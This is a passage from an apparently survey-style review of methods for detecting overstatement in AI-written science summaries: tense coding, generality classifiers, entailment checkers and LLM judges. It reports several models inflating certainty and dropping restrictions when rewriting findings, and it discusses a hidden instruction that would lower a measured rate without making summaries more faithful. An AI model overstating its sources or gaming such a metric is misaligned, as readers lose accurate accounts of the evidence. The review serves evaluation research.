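Counting a change from past to present tense as widening raises false alarms. Peters and Chin-Yee print nine randomly selected examples of widening, and in three of them almost nothing changed except the tense. In one, an abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. The summary said the study concluded that surgery "is associated" with fewer of these cancers, and kept both the population and the comparison with no surgery.

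The rules also miss real widening. If a summary changed "Women over 65 who walk daily sleep better" to "Older people who walk daily sleep better", the rules would detect no change, because both sentences are present-tense generics.

The results also depend on journals' house styles. Leading medical journals often report results in the past tense, and only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were generalised, compared with 88 of the 100 multidisciplinary ones. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them with the simple prompt, the medical count rose to 34 and the multidisciplinary count stayed at 88. Most multidisciplinary abstracts already had the top label, so a summary could widen them further without changing the score. The certainty classifiers have a similar ceiling.

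A model could also improve its score without becoming more faithful. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to summarise results in the past tense, which would probably cut the measured rate sharply. But one of their sources compared aspirin with enoxaparin, another drug that prevents blood clots, in patients having hip or knee replacements for osteoarthritis, and counted clots within 90 days. The summary "Aspirin led to more clots than enoxaparin" is in the past tense but still omits the surgery, the osteoarthritis and the 90-day period.

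### When a generic or the present tense is harmless

A broader statement can be harmless if the evidence supports it. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that science needs generalisations and that the public wants to know what results mean now. But their study measures only departure from the source. To check which of the broader claims had enough support, they would have had to assess each source study's sample and how well it controlled for confounders.

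James and colleagues instead scored each claim against the evidence in its paper, but did not judge whether the claim was scientifically correct. By that standard, a summary could claim more than a cautious abstract without overstating the evidence. A useful detector could apply both tests, first flagging claims that depart from the source's wording and then checking whether the paper's evidence supports them.

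The present tense can also be harmless if readers don't take it to mean anything broader. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and 100 runs of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Participants rated how widely 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Each conclusion was worded as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge.

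On average, the past tense lowered these ratings by 0.36 points and hedging lowered them by 0.30. Tense therefore has a small effect on how broadly readers take a claim. The past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's. Both models rated generics as applying more widely than laypeople did, which is a reason to be cautious about using such models to judge scope.

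Participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% chose the past tense and 6% chose the bare generic, which ChatGPT-5 chose 52% of the time. Yet the 2025 coding rules count a present-tense result as generalised even after "the results suggest that", so the wording most people preferred would count as an overgeneralisation if the source used the past tense throughout.

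Mathematics offers a cleaner test because the effect of a restriction can be worked out exactly. *Objects Without Morphisms* (2026) examined how Claude Opus 5 restated 45 mathematical statements more abstractly. The model dropped a restriction in 37 statements, but in 21 of these the restriction had made no difference. It kept the restriction in 6 of the 12 cases where dropping it would make the statement false, but in only 1 of the 8 where the wider statement would still be true of other objects. A checker that tested only for truth would miss the restrictions dropped in this last group. The sample is small and covers only one model, but it shows that counting dropped restrictions can greatly overstate the harm.

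### Classifiers for generality

Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues built an automatic detector of generics to collect examples for linguistic research. A parser first finds sentences with a plural subject without an article and a present-tense verb. A small language model then separates generics, such as "tigers have stripes", from statements about particular things, such as "tigers are in the front lawn". Its F1 is 0.97, although labelling every sentence generic would score 0.88 on the same test set. People checked 300 of the collected sentences and labelled 87% as generic.

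This detector would need changes before it could check summaries. It detects only generics at the start of a sentence and, by design, excludes those inside "that" clauses. All three of Peters and Chin-Yee's printed examples of newly introduced generics are in such clauses, after phrases like "the study suggests that". A developer would have to extract the reported claim and then run the detector on both the source and the summary.

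Wührl and colleagues trained SciBERT to compare a paper's finding directly with its public version and decide which was more general, or whether they were equally general. Its best macro F1 was 0.57, but the average over five training runs was 0.47. The model was best at recognising when the public version was more general, with an F1 of 0.72. However, this was the most common label, covering about half the pairs, so a program that always chose it would get an F1 of about 0.66 on that label. Three language models prompted with the labellers' instructions had macro F1 scores of only 0.22 to 0.33, but all three are now old. Wührl and colleagues found the classifier's performance too uneven across the labels and left generality out of their large-scale analysis.

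Noisy labels are partly to blame, but the question is also vague. If a rewrite widens the population but narrows the outcome, neither version is clearly more general. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, avoid this by checking only whether the abstracts of studies that test particular language models draw conclusions about those models or about AI as a class. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash to label 18,574 records and estimated, after a statistical correction, that 52.5% of the abstracts generalise to the class. They could not afford a full panel of human coders, so they relied largely on agreement between different language models. This is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can share a mistake.

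### Checking each restriction separately

The same approach can cover several restrictions at once. Medical researchers describe a trial by its population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO). *PlainQAFact* (2025) describes a dataset, FactPICO, in which people labelled language models' plain-language summaries of randomised trials on these elements. A detector could extract each element from the source and the summary and check whether the summary kept it.

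One of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples shows what this would add. In summarising a trial of dulaglutide, LLaMA 3.3 called the diabetes drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood-sugar control in young people. The table compares that sentence with the abstract's conclusion and adds a row for time.

| Element | Abstract's conclusion | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Youths with type 2 diabetes |
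| Intervention | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | No dose |
| Comparator | Placebo | None |
| Outcome | Better blood-sugar control, no effect on body mass index | Better blood-sugar control, and safety |
| Time | 26 weeks | No limit |

A tense detector would flag only the summary's switch to the present tense. The table would show an editor which details could be restored even if the summary were in the past tense. It does not show which omissions matter. A short summary has to leave something out, and a reader may need the 26 weeks more than the exact dose.

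Some writing systems already check for widened conclusions. *meta-pipe* (2026), which automates reviews of medical studies, lists 12 overclaiming patterns. The list includes advice for all cancer patients based on a study of one type of breast cancer, and claims of long-term benefit based on 12 months of data. Both checks require information about the study as well as the wording of the claim.

*ScientistCrew* (2026), a system that writes and checks research papers, has an auditor that lists what a paper did not test, then judges every sentence that mentions one of those things or uses a universal word. On five papers, it caught four of the five overreaching sentences that people had found, while an earlier version caught three and raised at least as many false alarms. The developers wrote the rules after seeing those labels, so the gain of one sentence may not carry over to new papers. A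 simpler check in code, which used the auditor's list but no further judgement by a model, caught two, both in a paper where it also flagged five sentences that people accepted. One was the claim that "heavier noise worsens both kinds of error", although the study had tried only two noise rates.

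## Entailment and factual-consistency models

The detectors covered so far each track one property of a text, such as its hedges, causal verbs or tense. An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another, so in principle a single model could catch a lost hedge, an unsupported causal verb and a claim extended to a wider population. Developers already use these models to check summaries and chatbot answers for invented facts. There is little direct evidence on how well they catch overstatement, and most of it is discouraging.

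### Premise, hypothesis and three labels

Researchers call the first text the *premise* and the second the *hypothesis*. The model gives a probability to each of three labels: *entailment* (the hypothesis follows from the premise), *contradiction* (the premise rules it out) and *neutral* (neither). In an example from *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024), "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" entails "Sweat built up upon his face". "His face was dry" would contradict that premise, and "He had been running" would be neutral. Most entailment models are small language models fine-tuned on large collections of labelled pairs.

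To check a summary, a developer uses the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. Sources are usually much longer than the texts entailment models learned from, so factual-consistency checkers compare the two piece by piece. SummaC (2022) runs an entailment model on every pair of source and summary sentences. It then takes the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence and averages them, according to *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (Steen, Opitz and colleagues, 2023). A summary with two sentences whose highest probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.55.

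AlignScore takes a similar approach but uses longer chunks of the source, and its model was trained on several related tasks as well as entailment. MiniCheck, by Tang, Laban and Durrett, is a small fact-checking model that estimates whether a document supports a claim, so it has two labels instead of three.

Averaging sentence scores can hide an isolated overstatement. If nine sentences score 0.95 and a tenth, which has lost its hedge, scores 0.1, the summary still averages about 0.87. Anyone looking for overstatement should therefore check each sentence's score.

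Many newer checkers first have a language model split the output into separate claims, because one sentence can contain several. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares three ways of splitting a sentence that gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. RefChecker produces triples of subject, relation and object, and puts the year and the exclusion in separate triples. VeriScore keeps everything in one sentence. TriQua produces one triple and attaches the year and the exclusion to it as qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, VeriScore counts the whole claim as unsupported, while TriQua still counts the triple and the exclusion as supported.

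### Why a stronger claim should fail

"X causes Y" does not follow from "X may cause Y", because the second sentence leaves open that X has no effect. The reverse inference roughly holds, since whatever is true is also possible. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (2016) cites a scale by the linguist Laurence Horn that runs from "certain" through "likely" to "possible". A claim at one point on the scale entails the same claim at any weaker point, but not at a stronger one. Causal strength works similarly. If walking prevents falls, we would normally expect the two to be associated, but an association does not show that walking prevents falls.

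A strong claim entails a weaker version of itself only roughly, because people who say "may" usually imply that they don't know whether the claim is true. A reader who takes "walking may prevent falls" to mean that the question is open will deny that it follows from "walking prevents falls".

Running the model in both directions should reveal which text claims more. Suppose the source says "Walking probably prevents falls".

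| Output | Source entails output | Output entails source |
|---|---|---|
| Matched: "Walking is likely to prevent falls." | Yes | Yes |
| Inflated: "Walking prevents falls." | No | Yes |
| Deflated: "Walking may prevent falls." | Yes | No |

We can turn this into an estimate of the shift δ from source to output:

δ ≈ P(output entails source) − P(source entails output)

With a perfect model, the result is +1 for inflation, −1 for deflation and 0 for a match. It is also 0 when neither text entails the other, either because they make different claims or because a rewrite makes a claim more causal but less certain. A developer would have to separate those cases from true matches. The usual check tests only whether the source entails the output, so it cannot detect deflation.

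A more serious problem with the two-way test is that it compares everything the texts claim. If the output says "Walking probably prevents falls and costs nothing", the output still entails the source, but the source no longer entails the output. The test therefore reports inflation even though the certainty is unchanged. Leaving something out has the opposite effect. In the invented review of walking and falls, the more decisive rewrite dropped the clause about the two studies that found no difference. The source entails the rewrite, but the rewrite does not entail the source, so the test would classify this overstatement as a deflation.

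The test therefore suits only pairs that state the same single finding, and even for those, a published evaluation against labelled overstatements is hard to find. Belem and colleagues compared their LLM judge with human ratings, a random baseline and a certainty classifier, but not with an entailment model. Their control sets would work well for testing one, since the direction of each shift is known.

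The closest thing to an evaluation comes from Arakelyan and colleagues, who used two-way entailment to select paraphrases that kept the original meaning. Two people checked 100 of the resulting pairs and judged 99% of them equivalent. This supports the "matched" row of the table but provides little evidence about the other two rows. The language model that wrote the paraphrases was instructed to preserve the meaning, so there may have been few shifts in certainty for the test to miss.

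### How real models handle hedges

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests the logic most directly. It asked 29 language models what follows from sentences with words such as "might" and "probably", varying the wording and subject matter while keeping the logical form fixed. Only nine models beat a random baseline. Most leaned towards "yes" or "no" whatever the inference, and adding a negation to a question without changing its meaning changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

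This kind of consistent bias toward one answer would make the two-way test useless. The test would classify every pair of texts as making the same claim if the model always output "yes", and none if it always output "no". However, the benchmark tested models that answer questions, so it doesn't show how a dedicated entailment classifier would perform.

The evidence on dedicated classifiers consists mostly of examples. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) reports that an entailment model, given a sentence in which a sales associate accused a girl of stealing, predicted that the girl stole. The model also tended to treat anticipated events as having happened. The paper suggests that shared words can push the model towards predicting entailment. This matters for overstatement because "The authors suspect that walking prevents falls" contains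 every word of "Walking prevents falls". The examples come from a discussion of typical failures, which doesn't report how often they occur.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compares how well models judge entailment in general. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled by hand whether each of 80 claims, which language models had extracted from longer texts, followed from its source. An entailment model disagreed with their labels on 32 claims in one set-up and 12 in another, while GPT-4o with a detailed prompt disagreed on five. Prompted language models may therefore be a better basis for the two-way test than the older classifiers, if they aren't biased towards one answer.

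Entailment models can also change their label when a hypothesis is reworded but keeps its meaning. Arakelyan and colleagues took pairs that a model had labelled correctly and replaced the hypothesis with five paraphrases, each of which the same model classified as equivalent to the original. At least one paraphrase changed the label for 12.9% of pairs from the dataset the models were trained on, and for 23.7% of pairs from other datasets. The average rate for a single paraphrase must be lower, between 2.6% and 12.9% in the first case, depending on how many of the five changed the label. For more than half of the pairs whose label changed, the change was as drastic as a switch from entailment to contradiction.

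Complete checkers have the same weakness. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) rewrote summaries without changing their meaning and found that this changed the scores of all six metrics it tested. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply for paraphrased legal summaries. A score may therefore fall after a rewrite even if no hedge was lost.

Far fewer figures isolate lost hedges. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) studies AI systems that store notes from conversations and turn "someone said Alice was promoted" into a plain fact about Alice. Kwon asserts that factuality metrics would score such a note as correct, but reports no test of one. Kwon also asked a language model whether stored notes would mislead a later reader. The model passed 14 of the 20 notes that a human labeller had marked as misleading. The model often wrote in its explanations that the note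 had preserved the "core fact". However, some of the 20 notes had other faults rather than a lost hedge or attribution.

There seems to be even less evidence on quantifiers and causal verbs. Arakelyan and colleagues cite earlier tests of entailment models on quantifiers, but figures on how well these models detect a change from "is associated with" to "causes" are hard to find. A developer would need to build a small test set before relying on an entailment model to detect such changes.

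### Why the SPICED result does not settle the question

Wright and colleagues built the SPICED dataset, which pairs findings from papers with versions from news and tweets. They ran an entailment model on the pairs without training it on the dataset, and rescaled its probability of entailment to match the five-point human ratings. Its correlation with the ratings was only 0.36 overall, and slightly negative (−0.09) for tweets about computer science. MiniLM, a small model that measures sentence similarity, reached 0.74 overall, also without training on the dataset.

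A pair can get the top rating even if one version is more certain or more causal, so a perfect entailment model would lose points on this benchmark for rejecting the stronger version. The model's low score may therefore be due partly to correct rejections. The score is probably also lower because entailment models tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, while the human ratings are graded.

The 0.74 does not make the similarity model a good detector of overstatement either. MiniLM is an embedding model, and its similarity score is the same whichever sentence comes first, so it cannot show which text claims more. Such scores also barely change when a hedge is added. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), also by Kwon, an attributed version of "Alice is an admin" was closer to the plain claim (0.95) than a confident paraphrase was (0.90). A similarity model is useful for finding the source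 sentence that matches a claim, but another method has to compare their strength.

### Labels that seldom depend on a hedge

Entailment models can miss overstatement partly because of how researchers define entailment. In *Blindness to Modality Helps Entailment Graph Mining*, Guillou, Bijl de Vroe and colleagues (2021) use what they call the typical definition, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis most likely true. By that standard, "Walking probably prevents falls" arguably entails "Walking prevents falls". A model that accepts this inference has learned its task correctly, but it will miss that the second sentence claims more than the first.

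Ignoring hedges can even improve a system's scores. Guillou and colleagues built entailment graphs, collections of rules such as "being elected president entails running for president", by recording which verbs news stories used about the same people and organisations. They then removed events that the stories described only as possible, conditional or reported, expecting this to improve the rules. On a general test set, the filtered graph scored lower than one built from the same amount of unfiltered text (0.171 against 0.184 on a measure combining precision and recall). On sports results it scored higher (0.468 against 0.422), probably because journalists speculate about both teams winning and only one can. These graphs differ from the classifiers above, but the result shows that a system can score well on a general entailment test while ignoring hedges such as "may".

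The labels for factual-consistency checkers have a similar gap. Steen and colleagues discuss a chatbot reply that annotators labelled faithful. It correctly compared American pancakes to Scotch pancakes, but first said "I love American pancakes", which nothing in the source supports. Steen and colleagues list hedging among the other parts of a chat reply that annotators often disregard. To match such labels, they added irrelevant phrases to their training pairs and left the labels unchanged, so that the model would learn to ignore them. This helped on dialogue, but if the phrases include hedges, it would make a model less useful for detecting overstatement.

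The same issue arises with attributions in news summaries. Kwon used a program that flags lost hedges, attributions and conditions to check 4,800 sentences from an existing summary benchmark. The program rejected 37.5% of the sentences that all three of the benchmark's annotators had called clean. Some of these rejections were false alarms. But Kwon also points out that dropping "according to the AP" is appropriate in a news summary, whereas it loses important information in a stored memory.

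The instructions for some checkers exclude certainty errors. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to look for only five types of error, none of which explicitly covers certainty. Three concern nouns, predicates and quantities, and the other two concern whether the wrong information comes from the source or from outside it.

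### What a yes-or-no verdict leaves out

Overstatements usually belong under "neutral", since "walking may prevent falls" and "walking prevents falls" can both be true. But faithful texts that are wrongly flagged also tend to be labelled neutral. Steen and colleagues examined about 2,700 faithful texts to which their basic model gave almost no probability of entailment, and found that it had labelled nearly all of them neutral. Texts it labelled as contradictions were nearly always unfaithful.

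They therefore subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, which improved the model's average results. The adjusted score is better at finding outputs that contradict the source, but not those that merely go beyond it. An output that drops a hedge, and that the model correctly labels neutral, scores near 0, as do thousands of faithful texts.

Checkers that return only "supported" or "not supported" lose even more information. They label invented facts, contradictions and small exaggerations alike as "not supported". Wright (2022) argues in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* that true-or-false verdicts miss many of the subtle changes common in science journalism. The probability behind the verdict doesn't measure how much a text exaggerates either, because it estimates only how likely "supported" is to be the right label. The certainty classifiers'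 P(certain) has the same flaw.

*Ordinal Common-sense Inference* suggests a possible repair. It replaces the three labels with grades of how likely the hypothesis is given the premise, such as "very likely", "likely", "possible" and "impossible". The hypothesis "Walking prevents falls" would be "likely" if the source used "probably" and only "possible" if it used "may". A checker with these labels could score dropping "may" as a larger inflation than dropping "probably". But labellers would have to agree on the levels, and they already struggle to agree on levels of certainty.

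### When splitting strips the qualifiers

Splitting an output into claims can change its meaning before the checker compares the claims with the source. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical chatbot that wrote that if certain tests are rare or uncommon, "they may recommend that you see a specialist". The splitter from FActScore, an influential early checker, dropped the "if" and produced the claims "The tests are rare" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist".

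Huang and colleagues labelled all the claims that three systems extracted from three chatbot responses. FActScore's splitter dropped a condition or modifier in 17 of its 75 claims, and their own system did so in 4 of 39. VeriScore dropped none, but it extracted only ten claims. It found nothing to check in about 15% of the full set of 300 responses.

The effect of a lost qualifier depends on what the output said:

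- **The output kept the source's hedge.** "Walking may prevent falls" becomes "Walking prevents falls", which the source does not support. The checker raises a false alarm.
- **The output added emphasis or scope.** "Walking definitely prevents falls at any age" becomes "Walking prevents falls". If the source said exactly that, the checker misses the overstatement.
- **The output had already dropped the hedge.** The splitter has nothing left to remove, and the result depends on the entailment model.

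A splitter that accidentally drops hedges will therefore often penalise the outputs that best preserved them. Some splitters remove attributions deliberately. Huang and colleagues treat "They said" before a claim as a fault, because it can interfere with the model that checks the claim. Removing attributions makes sense when checking medical advice against textbooks, but not when checking whether a summary has turned one person's opinion into a fact.

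Liu and colleagues measured how often splitting a text into separate claims distorts them. They had two large language models compare each claim with the text it came from, and told them to fail any claim that had lost a "might", a "could" or an "if". On biographies, more than 99% of claims passed for all three systems tested, RefChecker, VeriScore and TriQua. On 200 longer answers about subjects such as business and virology, the pass rates were 91% to 93% for RefChecker, 96% to 97% for VeriScore and about 98% for TriQua. RefChecker extracted about 26 claims per answer, so about two per answer were wrong before any fact-checking began. The figures don't show how many of these failures involved hedges.

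An instruction to keep hedges may help, but checking that a splitter has followed it is harder. *CREDENCE* (2026) tells its splitter to keep the "same modality/reporting verb" and tests this with a list of 27 words. The list includes "said", "claimed" and "suggested" but not "may" or "might", so a splitter could drop either of those two without failing the test.

Liu and colleagues found that checking short claims whole, without splitting them, gave better overall results than TriQua with all five language models they tried, by 0.3 to 4 points of F1. But whole-claim checking may be worse at detecting overstatement. They examined 50 claims that TriQua had rejected but that whole-claim checking and the benchmark's label had both accepted. In 23 cases, the claim was flawed, for example because it overclaimed or had the wrong scope. In 20, TriQua had been too strict. Because the sample contains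 only disagreements, it doesn't show how common either error is, but it does show that a checker can score lower on this benchmark for correctly catching an overclaim.

TriQua's strict rule about "might" and "could" appears only in the instructions for checking the splitter. Under the instructions for checking a claim against its evidence, the model is supposed to focus on the core assertion and overlook differences in phrasing that don't change the meaning, and it could easily treat a missing "may" as one of those differences. Adding the strict rule to these instructions and running the result on Belem and colleagues' control sets would be an easy way to test whether it helps.

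## Language models as judges of which text is more certain

Another way to compare two texts is to ask a general-purpose language model which sounds more certain. Belem and colleagues built such a judge and tested it against human ratings and on edits known to raise or lower certainty. They then used it to measure how often other models change the certainty of the sentences they rewrite.

### How the judge reaches a verdict

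The judge is GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Its prompt calls the texts "Text A" and "Text B" because labels such as "Original" and "Modified" could bias the answer. The prompt also gives two worked examples. In the first, the statement that a drug "is a known effective treatment" is clearly more certain than a statement that trials suggest it "could work". The second compares "is a known effective treatment" with a statement that evidence "demonstrates the efficacy" of the drug, and the correct answer is no clear difference.

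The model first has to write out what makes each text sound certain or uncertain. It then picks one of five answers: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B, or clearly B.

Language models can favour a text because of its position, so Belem and colleagues ask the judge twice, swapping the texts the second time. Suppose the source is Text A the first time and Text B the second. If the answers are "slightly B" and then "clearly A", both favour the rewrite, and the weaker one counts, so the rewrite is rated slightly more certain. If both answers are "slightly B", the first favours the rewrite and the second favours the source, so the pair counts as a tie.

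Contradictions of this kind occurred in 7% to 13% of paraphrases of scientific findings and 10% to 18% of news-style rewrites, depending on which model wrote the text. Belem and colleagues read the judge's explanations and found that it often made similar arguments both times but favoured opposite texts. It also tended to examine the second text more thoroughly.

To check whether "tie" was a fair verdict, they gave the conflicting explanations to a stronger model, GPT-5.1. It called half of these pairs ties, found a drop in certainty in 11% and a rise in 4%, and contradicted itself on the other 34%. This mostly supports the rule. (The breakdown doesn't fit another of their figures, though. With GPT-5.1's help, the share of contradictory verdicts on paraphrases fell only from 10% to 6.6%, which would leave about two-thirds of the conflicts unresolved.)

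### What reasoning gains and costs

Belem and colleagues tried three versions of the judge on 100 pairs from each of their control sets, in which GPT-5.1 and Gemini had made a finding less certain, more certain or equally certain. The table shows how many of each 100 pairs got each result. "Inconsistent" here includes pairs that the judge rated a tie in only one of its two calls.

| Judge | Drops found | Rises found | Unchanged: tie | Unchanged: inconsistent | Unchanged: false shift |
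|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52 | 69 | 76 | 21 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88 | 80 | 73 | 23 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning | 99 | 91 | 62 | 25 | 13 |

With reasoning, the judge found 91 of the 100 rises in certainty in a control set that barely changed the trained classifiers' typical scores. Reasoning also raised the number of false shifts from 4 to 13. Belem and colleagues report that the judge over-analyses small differences, such as "may serve" against "could function as", and ends up rating one as more certain. The prompt doesn't specify how large a difference has to be to matter.

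Asking the reasoning judge about each pair twice, and counting inconsistent verdicts as ties, reduces the number of false shifts. The judge then handles 87 of the 100 unchanged pairs correctly, whereas a single call would have reported some of the 25 inconsistent pairs as shifts. Some of the 13 false shifts may be real, since the researchers often disagreed about whether pairs in this set were equally certain.

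These counts come from an earlier prompt that allowed only three answers (Text A, Text B or a tie). Belem and colleagues say the final five-answer prompt also agrees well with the control sets but don't publish its counts. The edits are also easier to judge than ordinary rewrites, because little else in the sentence changes.

Research on judges of general answer quality gives mixed support for making the model reason first and for swapping the order of the texts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared ways of reducing bias in five models. On LLMBar, a test set in which one answer is always better, reasoning first was the best single strategy for three of them. Swapping the order significantly hurt three models on adversarial examples. This matters less when judging certainty, because a faithful rewrite should tie with its source, and contradictory verdicts from the two orders are often a sign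 of a tie.

### Scoring one text at a time

Belem and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 nano to give single sentences an absolute score from 0 to 1. The median difference between the original sentence and its edited version was about zero. The model often gave both versions the same score, which they attribute to the lack of a reference point.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is unfair. The absolute scores came from the smallest model, whose replies were limited to 20 tokens (about 15 words), which left no room to reason. The same model also did poorly at comparing pairs directly, finding only 52 of the 100 drops, so some of the final judge's advantage must come from using a better model and letting it reason. A fairer test would have GPT-5.4 mini reason about each text separately before scoring it.

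Researchers still use absolute scores for other purposes. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a prompt that rates a statement's assertiveness from 0.0 to 1.0. The prompt gives the top score to an answer that "punts the question", so if a developer used it to check summaries, a summary that stated no finding would count as fully assertive.

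*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a method between absolute scoring and direct comparison. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, read whole articles from eight journals and identified each article's main result. It then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the abstract, discussion and conclusion each claimed that result. The model gave all three ratings in one reply, so it could rate each section relative to the others.

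In six of the eight journals, the discussion had the lowest average rating. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections had similar ratings. Thelwall didn't compare the ratings with human ones, because the aim was to learn how language models would interpret the articles, so the ratings can't show that readers would find the abstracts bolder. Unlike Belem and colleagues' judge, the model could also identify which section it was rating, which may have biased it toward rating discussions as cautious.

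If the pattern is real, a summary could match a paper's abstract exactly and still sound more certain than the discussion section, so the developer of any check against a paper has to decide which section counts as the source.

### How well the judge agrees with people

For the human comparison, Belem and colleagues used 240 scientific findings, each paired with a language model's rewrite. They recruited 138 US adults with at least an undergraduate degree and kept 129 after quality checks. Each person compared 20 pairs on the same five-point scale the judge used, so each pair got an average of about 11 ratings.

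The annotators didn't agree much (an alpha of about 0.25), so Belem and colleagues compared each person with the average of the others, and the judge with the human average. The mean rank correlation (Kendall's τ-b) was 0.34 for individual annotators and 0.47 for the judge. Ignoring ties, this means that a typical annotator puts two pairs in the same order as the group about 67% of the time, and the judge about 73% of the time. The judge also beat the best trained classifier by 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.25).

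This is good evidence that the judge can replace a single typical annotator in studies that compare large sets of rewrites. It is much weaker evidence for relying on any one verdict, because the judge's ordering differs from that of the annotators as a group in about a quarter of the comparisons.

The correlation also doesn't validate the rate of distortion, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. If the judge scored every rewrite one step higher than people do, the correlation would hardly change, but many ties would be counted as inflation. To validate the rate, we would need to know how often people and the judge agree that there is no clear difference.

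The annotators may also agree with each other more than ordinary readers would, because they had to choose the majority's answer on at least four of five screening examples to take part. They rated only scientific findings, so the judge's results on radiology reports were not checked against human ratings. The judge seems to have made a mistake on one of the published radiology examples. The source said that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and the rewrite said that it "is difficult to determine whether or not there is fluid". Both leave the question open, but the judge gave the rewrite the highest possible score for added certainty.

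### Why earlier prompted models did worse than trained ones

In 2024, Wührl and colleagues found that trained classifiers clearly outperformed prompted language models. On certainty, their two classifiers had average macro F1 scores of 0.53 and 0.59, while the best prompted model scored 0.30. Belem and colleagues' result seems to contradict this, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

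Wührl and colleagues prompted Llama 2 (13B), Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, which are old and fairly small. The models assigned each finding a level of certainty without seeing its counterpart, and each model almost completely failed on one of the three levels. Llama 2 had an F1 of 0.04 for "certain", and the other two scored 0.05 or less for "somewhat certain". The trained classifiers had an advantage because they could learn from hundreds of labelled examples how the labellers separated the levels. The prompted models had only the labellers' instructions, which gave conflicting examples for sentences with "can".

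A direct comparison avoids having to set a cutoff, but that doesn't seem to have been enough to make the older models reliable. To measure sensationalism, Wührl and colleagues had three models pick the most and least sensational of four findings. Mixtral's scores correlated with people's at 0.57, close to the 0.61 of the best of the trained models, but Llama 2 reached only 0.24 and Mistral 0.10. All three did badly at choosing the more general of two findings.

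A better model also helps. In Belem and colleagues' control tests, switching from GPT-5.4 nano to GPT-5.4 mini with the same method raised the number of drops found from 52 to 88. The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence of how well current models can compare two texts. It does suggest that a classifier trained on pairs could be worth building, since training helped so much when the models labeled single texts.

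### How often language models change certainty

Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of which they selected for their hedges. The table gives the certainty distortion (CD) the judge found, in percent.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
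| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of these shifts are small. Counting only the verdicts "clearly A" and "clearly B" lowers the rate for news-style rewrites from 44–75% to 4–16%. The lowest rates in the table, such as 12.5%, could consist entirely of false alarms, because the judge also reported shifts in 13 of 100 unchanged pairs.

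Belem and colleagues suggest that radiology rates are lower because models have no information about the individual patient, and so have no familiar, more confident wording to use instead. The prompts may be a simpler explanation. The prompt for scientific paraphrases included the instruction to "avoid copying phrases from the provided text", which pushes models to reword hedges as well. The prompt for radiology paraphrases had no such instruction, and the plain-language prompt required models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

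Most of the models raised the certainty of sentences more often than they lowered it. On scientific findings, Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both roughly equally often. On radiology sentences, every model except Llama raised certainty more often than it lowered it. Llama raised it 0.6 times as often as it lowered it.

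The judge could be slightly biased towards finding rises in certainty, since 9 of its 13 false shifts were rises. But the trained classifier of overall certainty found the same pattern in scientific paraphrases. It detected rises in 20.7% of Claude's paraphrases and falls in 10.6%. For Gemini, the figures were 27.2% and 8.8%. Because this classifier tends to miss rises, this result is fairly strong evidence that these models inflate certainty.

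Shorter outputs were more likely to sound more certain, perhaps because the models dropped hedges while shortening claims. But several models also raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of news-style rewrites whose length was within one word of the source's. Claude and Gemini often used stronger verbs, such as "discovered", which take no more space than weaker ones.

Larger models didn't consistently distort less. In the Claude family, distortion in news-style rewrites fell from 74.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Opus 4.7. In the GPT-5.4 family, it was 44.3% for nano, 39.5% for mini and 46.1% for the full model. The judge is GPT-5.4 mini, so it might have favoured its own rewrites, but the trained classifier also ranked mini's as the least distorted of the family. The experiments ran from March to May 2026, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

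### Repeated rewriting and whole documents

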